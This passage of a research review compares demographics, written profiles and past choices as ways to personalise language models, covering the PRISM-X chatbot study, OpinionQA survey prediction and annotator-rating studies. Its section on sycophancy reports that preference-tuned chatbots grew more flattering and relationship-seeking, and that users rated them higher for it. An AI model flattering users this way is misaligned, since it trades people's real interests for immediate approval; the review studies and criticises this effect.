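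3. Training uses every recorded choice twice, once with the person's own embedding and once with a generic embedding that everyone shares. The two count equally. Training adjusts the language model, the components and the weights together.
4. When the person returns, the system looks up their embedding from their user ID. Someone new gets the generic embedding.

Therefore, only ten weights in the model are specific to each person. In PRISM-X, these weights came from the person's choices alone, without demographic attributes.

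### Individual history added little to pooled preferences

The table compares the four models. The last four rows are relative to the generic model.

| Measure | Prompted | Generic | Pooled | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite after one reply | 17.7% | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Odds ratio, favourite after one reply | 0.80 | 1 | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Odds ratio, ranked first after the conversation | 0.80 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
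| Difference in rating (points out of 100) | −3.61 | 0 | +4.33 | +5.78 |
| Difference in what people would pay per week | −$0.22 | $0 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 |

The odds ratios here are close to the ratios of how often each model was the favourite. The individual model was the favourite 31.8% of the time and the generic model 22.0%, a ratio of 1.45. The odds ratio from the regression, which adjusts for technical errors, is 1.46.

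Most of the improvement came from training on PRISM choices in general. Participants rated the individual model only 1.46 points above the pooled one, a difference that was statistically significant (p = 0.035 after correction for multiple comparisons) but small compared with the unexplained variation among one person's ratings, which was typically about 22 points. The difference in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.054), and the difference in final rankings was not significant (p = 0.31). Using the full rankings, Kirk and colleagues estimated that a participant would prefer the individual model to the pooled one 51% of the time (95% confidence interval: 49% to 53%).

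One possible reason is that the histories were short. *Drift* (2025) points out that each PRISM user contributes at most 50 examples, too few to build a reliable reward model for that person. People may also agree on much of what makes a reply good. Kirk and colleagues raise a third possibility, that the pooled model was already partly personalised. If people who ask about a subject tend to like similar replies, the model can infer some of their preferences from the message alone. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

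It also had no model fine-tuned with demographic attributes. Its only evidence on demographics comes from the prompted model.

### Demographics against a written summary

GPT-4o wrote each person's summary from their demographic attributes, their description of their values, their instructions for an ideal AI system, and their past conversations, including which replies they had chosen and rejected. The summary prompt contained this summary, the person's instructions and their demographic attributes. Comparing the two prompts therefore shows only what history and stated preferences add to demographics.

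Kirk and colleagues report mean ratings of 52 for the demographic prompt and 59 for the summary prompt. Yet they also describe the differences between prompting conditions as minimal, and the regressions in their appendix support that description. With model size taken into account, the demographic prompt scored only 0.91 points lower than the summary prompt, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.71 points lower to 1.90 points higher. Model size mattered more: the 70B model scored 6.00 points lower than the 8B model. The regression implies these average ratings for conversations without technical errors:

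| Prompt | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and demographics | 58.4 | 52.3 |
| Demographics only | 57.4 | 51.4 |

The reported means of 52 and 59 are close to the lowest and highest figures in this table, which come from models of different sizes. If the means refer to those two versions, most of the seven-point gap is due to model size.

The other measures show no advantage for the summary either. The demographic prompt had slightly higher odds of producing the favourite first reply (odds ratio 1.07, interval 0.84 to 1.36) and of being ranked first (1.07, interval 0.80 to 1.42). The summary could still have a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect, but these results are not good evidence that it improved on demographics. They don't support using demographics either, because the prompted model did worse overall than the generic one.

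This is consistent with PersonalRewardBench, where written personas did about as well as demographics, and showing a large model the person's actual choices did better. PRISM-X did not test a prompt containing actual choices.

Errors in the descriptions may be part of the problem. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a language model list facts about users from their real conversations and asked people to check them. The most common error was overgeneralisation, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Models also treated 20% to 40% more of these facts as relevant to a new request than people did. In 54.6% of cases, people judged the personalised replies no better than generic ones. This was despite the models tested including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are much stronger than the Llama models in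 PRISM-X. The judges were not the users, so they could have missed improvements only the user would notice.

### Shorter replies and the prompting penalty

The researchers instructed all the models to keep replies to about 50 words, but reply lengths still differed. First replies averaged 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the generic one and 355 for the two fine-tuned ones. Participants tended to choose longer replies. In a regression that also included reply style, each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57.

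Adjusting for reply length raised the prompted model's odds ratio from 0.80 to 0.98 for first choices and from 0.80 to 1.00 for final rankings. It also reduced the model's rating penalty from 3.61 to 1.96 points. Shorter replies can therefore account for nearly all of the penalty in choices and rankings, and almost half of it in ratings.

Length also explains much of the advantage of fine-tuning. Adjusting for it lowered the pooled model's odds ratio for first choices from 1.31 to 1.02 and the individual model's from 1.46 to 1.14. The individual model kept some advantage over the generic one, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that individual tuning does more than lengthen replies. The evidence that it beats pooled tuning is weaker. After the full conversation, both models had an adjusted odds ratio of 1.19, and the adjustment reduced the rating gap between them from 1.46 to about 0.7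 points. This adjustment may overcorrect, though, because people might talk for longer with a model they like.

The preference for longer replies may not apply to chatbots that already write at length. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, compiled 1,000 test cases from conversations in which users of a Chinese AI assistant had given negative feedback. The most common failings were excessive length, misunderstanding the request and leaving the task incomplete, which together accounted for 63.8% of cases.

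### Sycophancy as a side effect

Kirk and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to score the chatbots' behaviour from 1 to 10. The two fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, which includes acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences. They also gave more specific answers (+0.46) and were slightly less willing to take a position (−0.11).

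Participants rewarded most of these changes. With reply length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy and 1.11 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the changes from fine-tuning gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These estimates are rough because the experiment did not vary one trait at a time, but they suggest that the fine-tuned models were popular partly because they were more flattering and friendly, as well as more useful.

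Sycophancy also built up within conversations with the fine-tuned models. When a user's message scored one point higher on sycophancy, the model's reply tended to score 0.15 points higher. When the model's score rose by one point, the score of the user's next message rose by about 0.06 points.

Predicting what people will reward is therefore different from serving them well. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan may rate flattery highly and later lose money on the plan. PRISM-X cannot show whether such harm occurred, because the experiment took participants 52 minutes on average. Kirk and colleagues cite other research linking sycophantic AI to less prosocial behaviour, and relationship-seeking AI to emotional attachment. Individual history does not solve this problem if it consists of the same kind of immediate judgement. The individual model had the highest average scores of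 the four for both sycophancy and relationship-seeking.

### Which kinds of personalisation people accept

After the conversations, participants rated six ways of personalising an AI system. They scored each from 0 to 100 on how useful it would be, how much control it would leave them and how comfortable they would feel with it. The figures below come from the study's regressions.

| Source of information | Usefulness | Control | Comfort | Average |
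|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions written by the user | 76.9 | 73.6 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| Ratings of replies | 73.7 | 69.6 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| Full chat history | 71.3 | 58.3 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| Demographics | 63.9 | 58.0 | 60.2 | 60.7 |
| Psychological characteristics | 55.7 | 46.6 | 46.9 | 49.7 |
| Physical reactions, recorded by camera | 41.5 | 33.9 | 32.1 | 35.8 |

Kirk and colleagues call the first two methods active, because the user deliberately provides the information, and the other four passive. Acceptability averaged 74.2 for active methods and 52.5 for passive ones. Cameras and psychological profiling lower the passive average, so it understates how acceptable people found the use of chat history and demographics.

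Behavioural history can be collected actively, through ratings, or passively, through chat history. Participants were much more comfortable with a system learning from their ratings than from everything they had typed, even though they considered the two almost equally useful. They accepted chat history only slightly more than demographics. The question about demographics mentioned age, gender and education, and people might have been less willing to share their religion or ethnicity. Participants had also just spent most of an hour rating chatbots for pay, which may have made ratings seem more acceptable than they would to the general public.

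### Simulated users matched individuals poorly

Finally, Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographic attributes, their description of their values and their instructions for an ideal AI system, but none of their past choices. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four chatbots. In the other, it held its own conversations with the chatbots before ranking them.

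The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare these rankings with the participant's own. Four chatbots form six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by six. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. The simulated users scored 0.22 (about 61% of pairs in the right order) when they read the real conversations and 0.11 (about 56%) when they held conversations of their own. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed with each other with a tau of 0.57, or on about 79% of pairs.

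Some of the error came from the order in which GPT-4o saw the chatbots, not from the profiles. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot in its list best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%. Human participants showed only a slight preference for one position. The results therefore do not measure how much information a profile contains, and a newer or specially trained simulator might use the same profile better.

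The simulated users were also more alike than the people they represented. They favoured general debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real participants raised abortion, UK immigration or the Israel–Palestine conflict. The simulated users often repeated details from their profiles word for word, scoring 3.62 out of 10 for this, compared with 1.36 for real participants.

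P-DPO had looked more successful in earlier tests with simulated users. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge replies in place of 20 PRISM participants, and P-DPO models won between 62% and 66% of 76 comparisons with an ordinary DPO model, compared with the 51% estimated from real people's rankings in PRISM-X. The earlier tests also differed in that both models received the users' written profiles and ties counted as wins for both. Half of the 20 users were not in the training data, so P-DPO could only use the generic embedding for them.

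## OpinionQA: predicting survey answers from demographics, ideology and earlier answers

PRISM contains no measure of ideology, so it cannot be used to measure how well people's politics predict their preferences. Pollsters usually record respondents' party, political outlook and demographic attributes, and they ask thousands of people the same multiple-choice questions.

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA in 2023 from 15 Pew Research Center polls. Its 1,498 questions cover subjects from guns and abortion to automation. The researchers used it to test whose opinions nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs most resembled. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each answer choice with the percentage of a group's members who picked it.

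The alignment score takes the order of the choices into account. Suppose there are four choices, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that puts all its probability on the second choice is one step away, and a model that puts it all on the last is three steps away. The score is 1 minus the distance divided by the maximum of three steps, so the first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.

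With no group mentioned in the prompt, most models' answers matched the US public's about as closely as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change match each other. The researchers then tried to steer the models towards 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish people, on 500 contentious questions. They presented the group as an answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they counted only the version that worked best, which favours steering, but most models still improved only modestly. The improvement tended to be similar for every group, so the groups that the models had represented poorly were still represented less well than others.

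These models are long out of date, and the scores describe groups, not individuals.

### Adding a person's own answers

Hwang and colleagues used the same polls to predict individual answers. They sampled 100 people for each of 15 topics and set aside a fifth of each person's answers, up to 16, as survey history. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 then predicted the person's other answers on that topic, without further training.

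The researchers used an embedding model to find the person's earlier answers that were most relevant to the new question. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The prompt included the three or eight answers whose lists were closest to the new question's list. For example, when the question was whether gun owners should take safety courses, one prompt included the person's main reason for owning a gun.

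The table shows the percentage of answers the model predicted correctly. The second score merges neighbouring choices, such as "very likely" and "somewhat likely".

| Information in the prompt | Exact answer | Merged choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 62% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% | 65% |
| Three most relevant answers | 51% | 67% |
| Eight most relevant answers | 52% | 68% |
| Eight answers and demographics | 53% | 69% |
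| Eight answers and ideology | 53% | 69% |
| Eight answers, demographics and ideology | 54% | 70% |
| All answers (up to 16), demographics and ideology | 51% | 69% |

Three relevant earlier answers predicted a person's response better than demographics and ideology combined. Once the model had eight answers, adding demographics improved accuracy by about one point, whether or not the prompt also included ideology. The margins of error are about one point and the published figures are rounded, so the true improvement could be close to zero or nearer to two points. Wang and colleagues also found that adding demographics to eight earlier answers helped slightly.

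Hwang and colleagues did not report testing demographics alone, so the four-point gain from the profile could come mostly from party and political outlook.

Choosing relevant answers mattered more than adding demographics. With the full profile in the prompt, accuracy was 54% with the eight most relevant answers and 51% with the complete history. The irrelevant answers seem to have lowered accuracy.

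Similarly worded questions can also mislead the model. In one case, it had to predict whether a Black Democrat would say that "supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement" described them well. It correctly predicted yes from the profile alone, but changed its prediction to no after seeing that the person had said "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well.

The value of each source varied by topic:

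| Topic | No information | Demographics and ideology | Eight answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 40% | 51% | 63% |
| Political views | 41% | 51% | 52% |
| Views on gender | 43% | 44% | 57% |
| Gender and leadership | 50% | 45% | 59% |
| Automation | 44% | 49% | 48% |

The profile accounted for nearly all the improvement in predicting political views, as one would expect when it includes party affiliation. It barely improved predictions of views about gender, while the person's earlier answers added 13 points. The profile made predictions of views on gender and leadership worse, perhaps because the model relied on stereotypes about who holds which view.

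### Are opinions and demographics "mutual predictors"?

Hwang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions and their demographics and ideologies "are not mutual predictors". They base this on the accuracy figures and two comparisons between pairs of respondents.

In the first, they took pairs with identical demographic attributes and measured how well their answers agreed using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

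κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each answer yes to half of a set of yes-or-no questions, they will agree 50% of the time by chance. If they agree 75% of the time, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Pairs of people with the same demographics mostly had kappas of around 0.4 to 0.5, which is moderate agreement. They still disagreed about a lot, so demographics are not enough to predict an individual's opinions.

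Kappa does not show how much of the agreement is due to demographics, though, because some answers are popular with almost everyone and the correction for chance does not remove the agreement this produces. Suppose 85% of people give the same answer to each question, and that answer is yes for half the questions and no for the rest. Two strangers would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of questions, giving a kappa of 0.49, even if demographics had no influence. To isolate the effect of demographics, the researchers would have needed to compare their pairs with random ones. The rise in accuracy from 43% to 47% is better evidence that the profile is informative, although the profile includes ideology as well as demographics.

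A kappa of 1 is also an unrealistic standard. Someone who answers evenly balanced yes-or-no questions twice and gives the same answer 80% of the time has a kappa of only 0.6 between the two sets of answers.

In a second comparison, on ideology, Hwang and colleagues counted two people as like-minded if 70% of their answers matched. On most topics, around 80% of like-minded pairs had different ideologies, which makes ideology look almost irrelevant.

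However, the paper's appendix shows that only about 16% of all pairs shared an ideology, so about 84% of like-minded pairs would have different ideologies even if ideology were unrelated to opinions. That 84% depends on how many ideology categories there are and how common each one is. Half of random pairs would match if there were two equally common ideologies, but only one in six would if there were six. Splitting "conservative" into two categories would increase the share of like-minded pairs with different ideologies even if nobody's opinions changed.

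Like-minded pairs shared an ideology more often than pairs overall on every topic, but the size of the difference varied. On political views, 40% of like-minded pairs shared an ideology, compared with 17% of all pairs. On privacy, the figures were 17% and 16%.

Hwang and colleagues also suggest that people who share an ideology are more likely to have similar opinions than people with similar opinions are to share an ideology. On guns, 53% of pairs with the same ideology were like-minded, while only 19% of like-minded pairs had the same ideology. But this difference arises because 45% of all pairs were like-minded on guns and only 16% had the same ideology. Pairs that matched on either one were about 1.2 times as likely as pairs overall to match on the other. Opinions and ideology predict each other, but only weakly on many topics.

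### Later studies

In studies from 2025 and 2026, earlier answers still usually predict individual opinions better than demographics and ideology do, but the advantage varies widely and sometimes almost disappears.

Pew polls often contain several questions on nearly the same point, so a model could have scored well in the original test by copying the person's answer to the closest one. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, tested this by asking 376 Americans how far they agreed with 64 statements adapted from OpinionQA. Given a person's answers to the eight most similar statements, GPT-4o predicted 45.2% of answers exactly. With eight answers on dissimilar subjects, it still predicted 41.9%, compared with a chance level of 29.4%. Copying therefore explains only part of the benefit. However, the researchers picked the dissimilar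 statements that correlated most strongly with the target in the survey data, which made prediction easier.

Other ways of choosing what goes into a prompt may work better than similarity of meaning. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of selecting five facts about each respondent in US and German surveys. Choosing the facts that correlated most strongly with answers to the target question worked better than asking a language model to choose. However, the study scored the overall distribution of answers, so the result may not hold for individual predictions.

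Suh, Moon and Chang (2025) ran the largest of these tests on OpinionQA in *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation*, with about 19,000 people and 284 questions. Each person's profile contained nine attributes, including party and ideology. They fine-tuned language models on some people's answers and tested them on other people's. With the profile alone, the best model, Mistral 7B, predicted 50.6% of answers correctly. Adding three relevant answers from the same person raised this to 56.3%, and adding eight raised it to 56.8%. This gain of about six points is close to the seven that Hwang and colleagues found. On questions absent from the training data, eight answers still added four points.

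Fine-tuning improved scores even more than personal history did. Without fine-tuning, Mistral scored 34.6% from the profile alone and 45.8% with eight earlier answers added. Part of the benefit of history in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned may therefore come from showing it how people answer such surveys.

Suh and colleagues tested simpler methods that separate the two sources, though they did not fine-tune a language model on earlier answers alone. A statistical model that used only the profile scored 50.2%. Matrix factorisation, which learns from patterns in who gives the same answers and does not use the profile, scored 52.1%. That two-point lead is smaller than the five-point lead in the original study, and the two methods differ in more than the information they use.

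*Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on four Pew polls and the General Social Survey, a long-running US study. Adding five relevant answers to a person's profile raised accuracy from 53.9% to 63.8% on the Pew poll about gender and leadership, and from 46.9% to 51.1% on the General Social Survey. But a language model had written these profiles from the person's own survey answers, so the gains show how much specific answers add to a general summary, not how much they add to demographics. This matches the PRISM result that past choices helped a large model more than a written persona did.

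The same study shows that a very short history can make predictions less accurate. The researchers also fine-tuned a small part of a model separately for each person. With all of a person's training answers, this version predicted 68.4% of answers on gender and leadership correctly, compared with 65.2% for a model shared by everyone. With a tenth of those answers, roughly two or three per person, its accuracy fell to 63.3%.

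*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) found almost no overall difference between users' profiles and their earlier positions as predictors on Debate.org, a website where people argued and voted on debates. Nine openly available models predicted which side 5,775 users took. The earlier positions were the oldest 80% of each person's record, and the models predicted the rest. These positions count as behavioural history because they were votes rather than survey answers. The profile included political and religious ideology. The table gives average macro F1 scores, which weight "agree" and "disagree" equally so that a model gains little by always predicting the more common answer.

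| Topic | No information | Profile | Earlier votes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Entertainment | 50.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Technology | 47.1 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| All topics | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |

Malone and colleagues attribute the pattern to social identity, which shapes views on politics and religion more than tastes in sport. A simpler explanation for part of it is that some profiles nearly give the answer, as when a profile describes someone as an atheist and the question is whether they believe in God. The researchers also gave the models each person's earlier votes on all subjects instead of selecting relevant ones, which probably made the history a weaker predictor.

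The clearest exception comes from the World Values Survey, an international study of social and political attitudes. *Beyond Demographics* by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), a different paper from the text-rating study of the same name, applied Hwang and colleagues' method to 400 US respondents. Adding the three most relevant opinions to demographics and ideology raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 32.3% to 33.1%. Of the two other models, one improved by 0.7 points and one got slightly worse. GPT-4o reached 37.0% with a different prompt that gave only continent, area of residence and education. Since less information gave a better score, the wording of the prompts probably affected these results more than the information in them.

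Demographics look more useful when the aim is to reproduce the answers of a whole population. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) used behavioural data to write descriptions of people, then had language models answer surveys based on those descriptions. Adding people's real demographic attributes brought the simulated answers substantially closer to the real distributions, but it also made some descriptions focus on surface attributes at the expense of interests and habits.

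## Five text-rating tasks: why demographic gains vanish for new people

People often disagree about whether a comment is offensive or an email is polite. Ratings of such texts are useful for comparing demographics with behavioural history as predictors, because each person rates dozens of texts and several people rate each one. Researchers can therefore test a model on new texts rated by people in its training data, and on ratings by people who are not in that data.

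*Beyond Demographics*, a 2025 study led by Matthias Orlikowski, combined five sets of text ratings by people in the US. Raters used a five-point scale, except in the safety task, where they answered yes, unsure or no.

| Task | Texts | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | 1,993 tweets | 261 | 12,516 |
| Offensiveness | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262 | 13,036 |
| Politeness | 3,718 emails | 506 | 25,042 |
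| Safety | 350 chatbot conversations | 104 | 36,050 |
| Sentiment | 14,071 tweets | 1,481 | 60,654 |

The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating of each text, using four kinds of input:

- the text alone
- the text and the rater's race, age, gender and education
- the text and a rater ID, such as "unique identifier 72"
- the text, the ID and the four attributes

None of the inputs included ideology. An ID is arbitrary, but during training it appears next to many of one person's ratings, so the model can learn how that person tends to rate. IDs therefore let the model use behavioural history without past ratings in the prompt.

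### Results for known and new raters

The team first tested the model on new texts rated by people in the training data. Adding demographics improved predictions in all five tasks, and adding IDs improved them much more. Using both worked about as well as using IDs alone. The paper plots these scores but doesn't list them. Each score is an average of 30 training runs, so even the small differences are fairly reliable.

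IDs helped most with texts that divided the raters. For those texts, the model with IDs came closest to predicting the real spread of ratings. The choice of input made little difference for texts where raters mostly agreed.

The team then trained new models and tested them on people all of whose ratings had been held back, such as 53 of the 261 intimacy raters. Adding demographics or IDs improved predictions negligibly, if at all, over using the text alone. This was expected for IDs, but demographics could have helped. If older people were generally stricter about offensive language, a model that had learned this could apply it to older people who weren't in its training data.

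### Demographics as a name tag

To find out what the model had learned from demographics, the team went back to the known raters and compared people whose combination of race, age, gender and education was unique in the test data with people who had one of the most common combinations. In the politeness data, for example, 24 raters were White women in their sixties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian woman in her sixties with a college degree.

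Demographics helped most with raters who had unique combinations of attributes, and gave no consistent or substantial gain for those with common combinations. The model seems to have used the attributes to tell individual raters apart. "Asian woman, 60 to 69, college degree" identified one person as reliably as "unique identifier 72", so the model could learn her habits without learning anything about Asian women or people in their sixties.

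Unique combinations are common in data of this kind. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) counted 177 combinations of the same four attributes plus occupation among the 262 offensiveness raters, and 293 among the 506 politeness raters.

Another possible explanation, which the team acknowledges, is that people with rare combinations of attributes have had unusual experiences that affect how they rate texts. But this would not explain why demographics did not help with common combinations, where the model had many similar people to learn from.

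A small example shows how the name-tag effect can mislead researchers. Suppose ten people rate borderline comments. Five are strict and call 90% offensive, and five are lenient and call 10% offensive. In the wider population, strictness is unrelated to demographics. A model given only the text predicts their ratings correctly half the time.

If all ten people have different demographic profiles, a model can learn which profiles belong to strict raters. It will then be right 90% of the time on new comments rated by these ten people. For new people it will still be right only 50% of the time, because it can't infer their strictness from their profiles.

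Now suppose the ten people share only two profiles. By chance, three of the five with profile A are strict, compared with two of the five with profile B. The model does best by predicting "offensive" for A and "not offensive" for B, which is right 3/5 × 90% + 2/5 × 10% = 58% of the time.

| Information about the rater | Known raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Profile, different for each rater | 90% | 50% |
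| Profile, shared by five raters | 58% | 50% |

Researchers who tested only on known raters would conclude that demographics improve accuracy by 40 points in one case and 8 in the other. Both figures are correct for these ten people, but neither is evidence about demographic groups. Adding more attributes would make the problem worse because more profiles would be unique.

### How much background explains

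Ratings may still be related to demographics, even though demographics didn't improve predictions for new raters. In the offensiveness task, for example, the model had only 183 people to learn from, which may be too few to detect a weak pattern. But demographics didn't help in the sentiment task either, where the model had 1,036 people to learn from.

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* suggests that any pattern is weak. Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier used regressions to divide the variance in ratings between the text and facts about the rater, which they call persona variables. These include demographics and, in some datasets, attitudes and behaviour. The five-task study shares three of their ten datasets. The table also includes a toxicity dataset that several of the studies below used.

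| Task | Persona variables | Text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Offensiveness | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Sentiment (attitudes included) | 3.6% | 29.3% | 67.1% |
| Toxicity (attitudes and behaviour included) | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |

The unexplained part includes lasting differences between individuals, which IDs can capture, but also inconsistency and momentary influences, which they can't. The regressions did not allow attributes to interact, so they may understate how much combinations of attributes could explain.

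By contrast, persona variables explained 71.9% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, though these variables again included attitudes and behaviour. Background facts can predict some things well, but not ratings of tweets and emails.

This also limits what demographic prompting can achieve. Hu and Collier had language models take the role of particular respondents and answer 21 questions from the same election survey. The best model captured about 81% of the variance that a regression could explain. When the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, however, the models' predictions often captured almost none of it.

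### Evidence in favour of demographics

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the five-task study. They used the toxicity dataset, in which about 17,000 people rated social media comments from 0 to 4. The raters' demographic profiles included political leaning and the importance of religion. The researchers also had the raters' answers to a short survey about their experience of online content, such as whether they considered toxic posts a problem. The table gives the average error in predicting an individual's rating.

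| Information added to the text | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and ID | 0.85 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| All three | 0.74 |

Demographics reduced the error, while IDs increased it. Demographics can't have helped only by identifying individual raters. The dataset had no rater IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers, and fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one person. The full set of answers therefore identified people exactly as well as the ID did, but the error was 0.69 with the answers and 0.92 with the ID.

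One possible reason is that the answers contain real information about how people who answer alike rate comments. Another is that the model could make better use of words than of arbitrary numbers, which is how Fleisig and colleagues prefer to explain the poor results with IDs. The model also had less chance to learn what an ID stood for, because each person in their study had rated only about 20 comments, compared with an average of at least 40 in the five-task study.

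Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) show in *Jury Learning* that rater IDs can be very useful in the same dataset. They adapted a recommender system that learns a separate set of numbers for each rater and each group, instead of putting the ID in the text. The average error was 0.90 with the comment alone, 0.81 with demographics and 0.61 with demographics and IDs. Fleisig and colleagues' model had an error of 0.80 with the same demographics and IDs. The difference suggests that IDs failed in Fleisig and colleagues' model because of the method, not because the raters' histories were uninformative.

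Gordon and colleagues did not test IDs without demographics. Orlikowski and colleagues did in 2023, on part of the same dataset, and found that adding demographics made no difference.

The demographic gains in both studies are also less certain than they look. Both studies split the data by comment, so most people in the test data had probably also rated comments in the training data. Neither study reports separate results for new people. In Fleisig and colleagues' study, adding only gender to the text raised the error from 0.88 to 1.0. Extra information should not make predictions that much worse, so some of the differences in the table may come from the training process.

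Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that earlier studies found no benefit from demographic attributes because they used only one at a time. Zhang and Çöltekin combined several, including ideology, to predict ratings of hate speech and toxicity. Their method learns a set of numbers for each demographic profile. Training moves two profiles' numbers closer together when people with those profiles give a text the same label, and further apart when they disagree.

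In the main results, this produced a very large improvement over a model that used only the text, though its size depended on the encoder, the model that embeds the texts. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which measure how well a model identifies the texts each person labelled hateful or toxic.

| Encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with profile | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with profile |
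|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 41.5 | 72.5 | 48.6 | 64.5 |
| BERT | 69.8 | 70.8 | 59.3 | 62.9 |
| RoBERTa | 70.2 | 71.0 | 61.3 | 64.5 |

With Sentence-BERT, the profile seems to add 31 points for hate speech, but with the other two encoders it adds only about one, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. So most of the 31 points reflect an unusually weak text-only model. The improvement of three to four points for toxicity is more convincing.

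Even this improvement could be partly due to the name-tag effect. Zhang and Çöltekin also divided their data by text, so nearly everyone in the hate speech test and about two thirds of the people in the toxicity test had contributed training data. Their method may strengthen the effect, since it adjusts each profile to match the labels of the people who have it. Separate scores for new raters or for people with common profiles would have settled the question, but they didn't report them.

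Xu and colleagues tested whether a model designed around demographics would do better than a fine-tuned Llama. Their model contains several smaller networks and uses two or three of them for each prediction, depending on the text, the rater and the rater's demographics. It beat the alternatives for nearly every demographic group in the toxicity and offensiveness data, while Llama again made poor use of demographics. However, the model also had rater IDs, and between 40% and 92% of raters, depending on the task, appeared in both the training and test data, so the improvement was not necessarily due to demographics.

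### Later tests of the same question

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) offers a statistical reason why studies disagree about demographics. Suppose one strict woman in her sixties rates 50 comments. If an analysis treats these as 50 independent ratings, they look like strong evidence that older women are strict, even though they all come from one person. Maurer and colleagues avoided this by giving each rater a personal baseline in their regressions.

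With these baselines, no demographic attribute had a clear overall effect on ratings of offensiveness or hate speech. In the offensiveness data, which the five-task study also used, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's, and men and women reacted differently to comments that named individuals. Demographics may therefore affect how people react to certain content without making a group stricter in general. Maurer and colleagues warn that the patterns varied considerably across the four datasets they studied.

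Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, compared the value of demographics and past ratings in a system that won a competition on predicting disagreement. The system uses a 12-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family and puts a person's past ratings into the prompt. They measured how much the error rose when they removed either the person's demographics or all but one of the past ratings.

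| Task | Past ratings in full prompt (average) | Error, full prompt | Error, no demographics | Error, one past rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 16 | 0.289 | 0.295 | 0.305 |
| Sarcasm | 29 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.185 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 35 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.216 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 29 | 0.270 | 0.268 | 0.321 |

Removing past ratings worsened predictions more than removing demographics did in every task. Removing demographics made a statistically significant difference only for irony, where the error rose by 0.006. The last two tasks had just four raters each, so the first two are better evidence. All of these raters were also in the training data, so the results do not show how well the system would work for new people.

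*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) used what people had written on Reddit to predict their verdicts on questions of social norms. Demographic facts were the most useful type of self-disclosure, but five of a person's comments on similar subjects predicted their verdicts better than any type of self-disclosure did. Using many or all of the person's posts made predictions worse. This matches the OpinionQA result that relevant answers helped more than a complete history.

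The main finding of the five-task study may not apply everywhere. All the raters were from the US, so the study could not test differences between countries. It used only four attributes, though adding more might not help. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding attributes to a prompt can reduce a language model's agreement with human raters. The five-task study repeated only part of its experiment with a second model, Mistral 7B, which showed the same pattern for known raters on intimacy and offensiveness but was not tested on new raters.

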